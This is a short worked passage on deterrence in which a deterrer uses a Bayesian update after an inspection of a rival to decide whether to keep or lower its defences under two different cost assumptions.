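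Inspection can still change what a deterrer should do. Suppose the deterrer initially puts the probability that the rival is risk-seeking at 20 per cent, and the inspection catches nine out of ten risk-seeking rivals and passes all the others. After a pass, the probability falls to 2.4 per cent. With the earlier costs, the stronger defence is worthwhile only if this probability is above 20 per cent, so the deterrer can lower its defences from 0.75 to 0.50. If a successful challenge costs ten times as much, the threshold is 2 per cent and the deterrer should keep the stronger defence.
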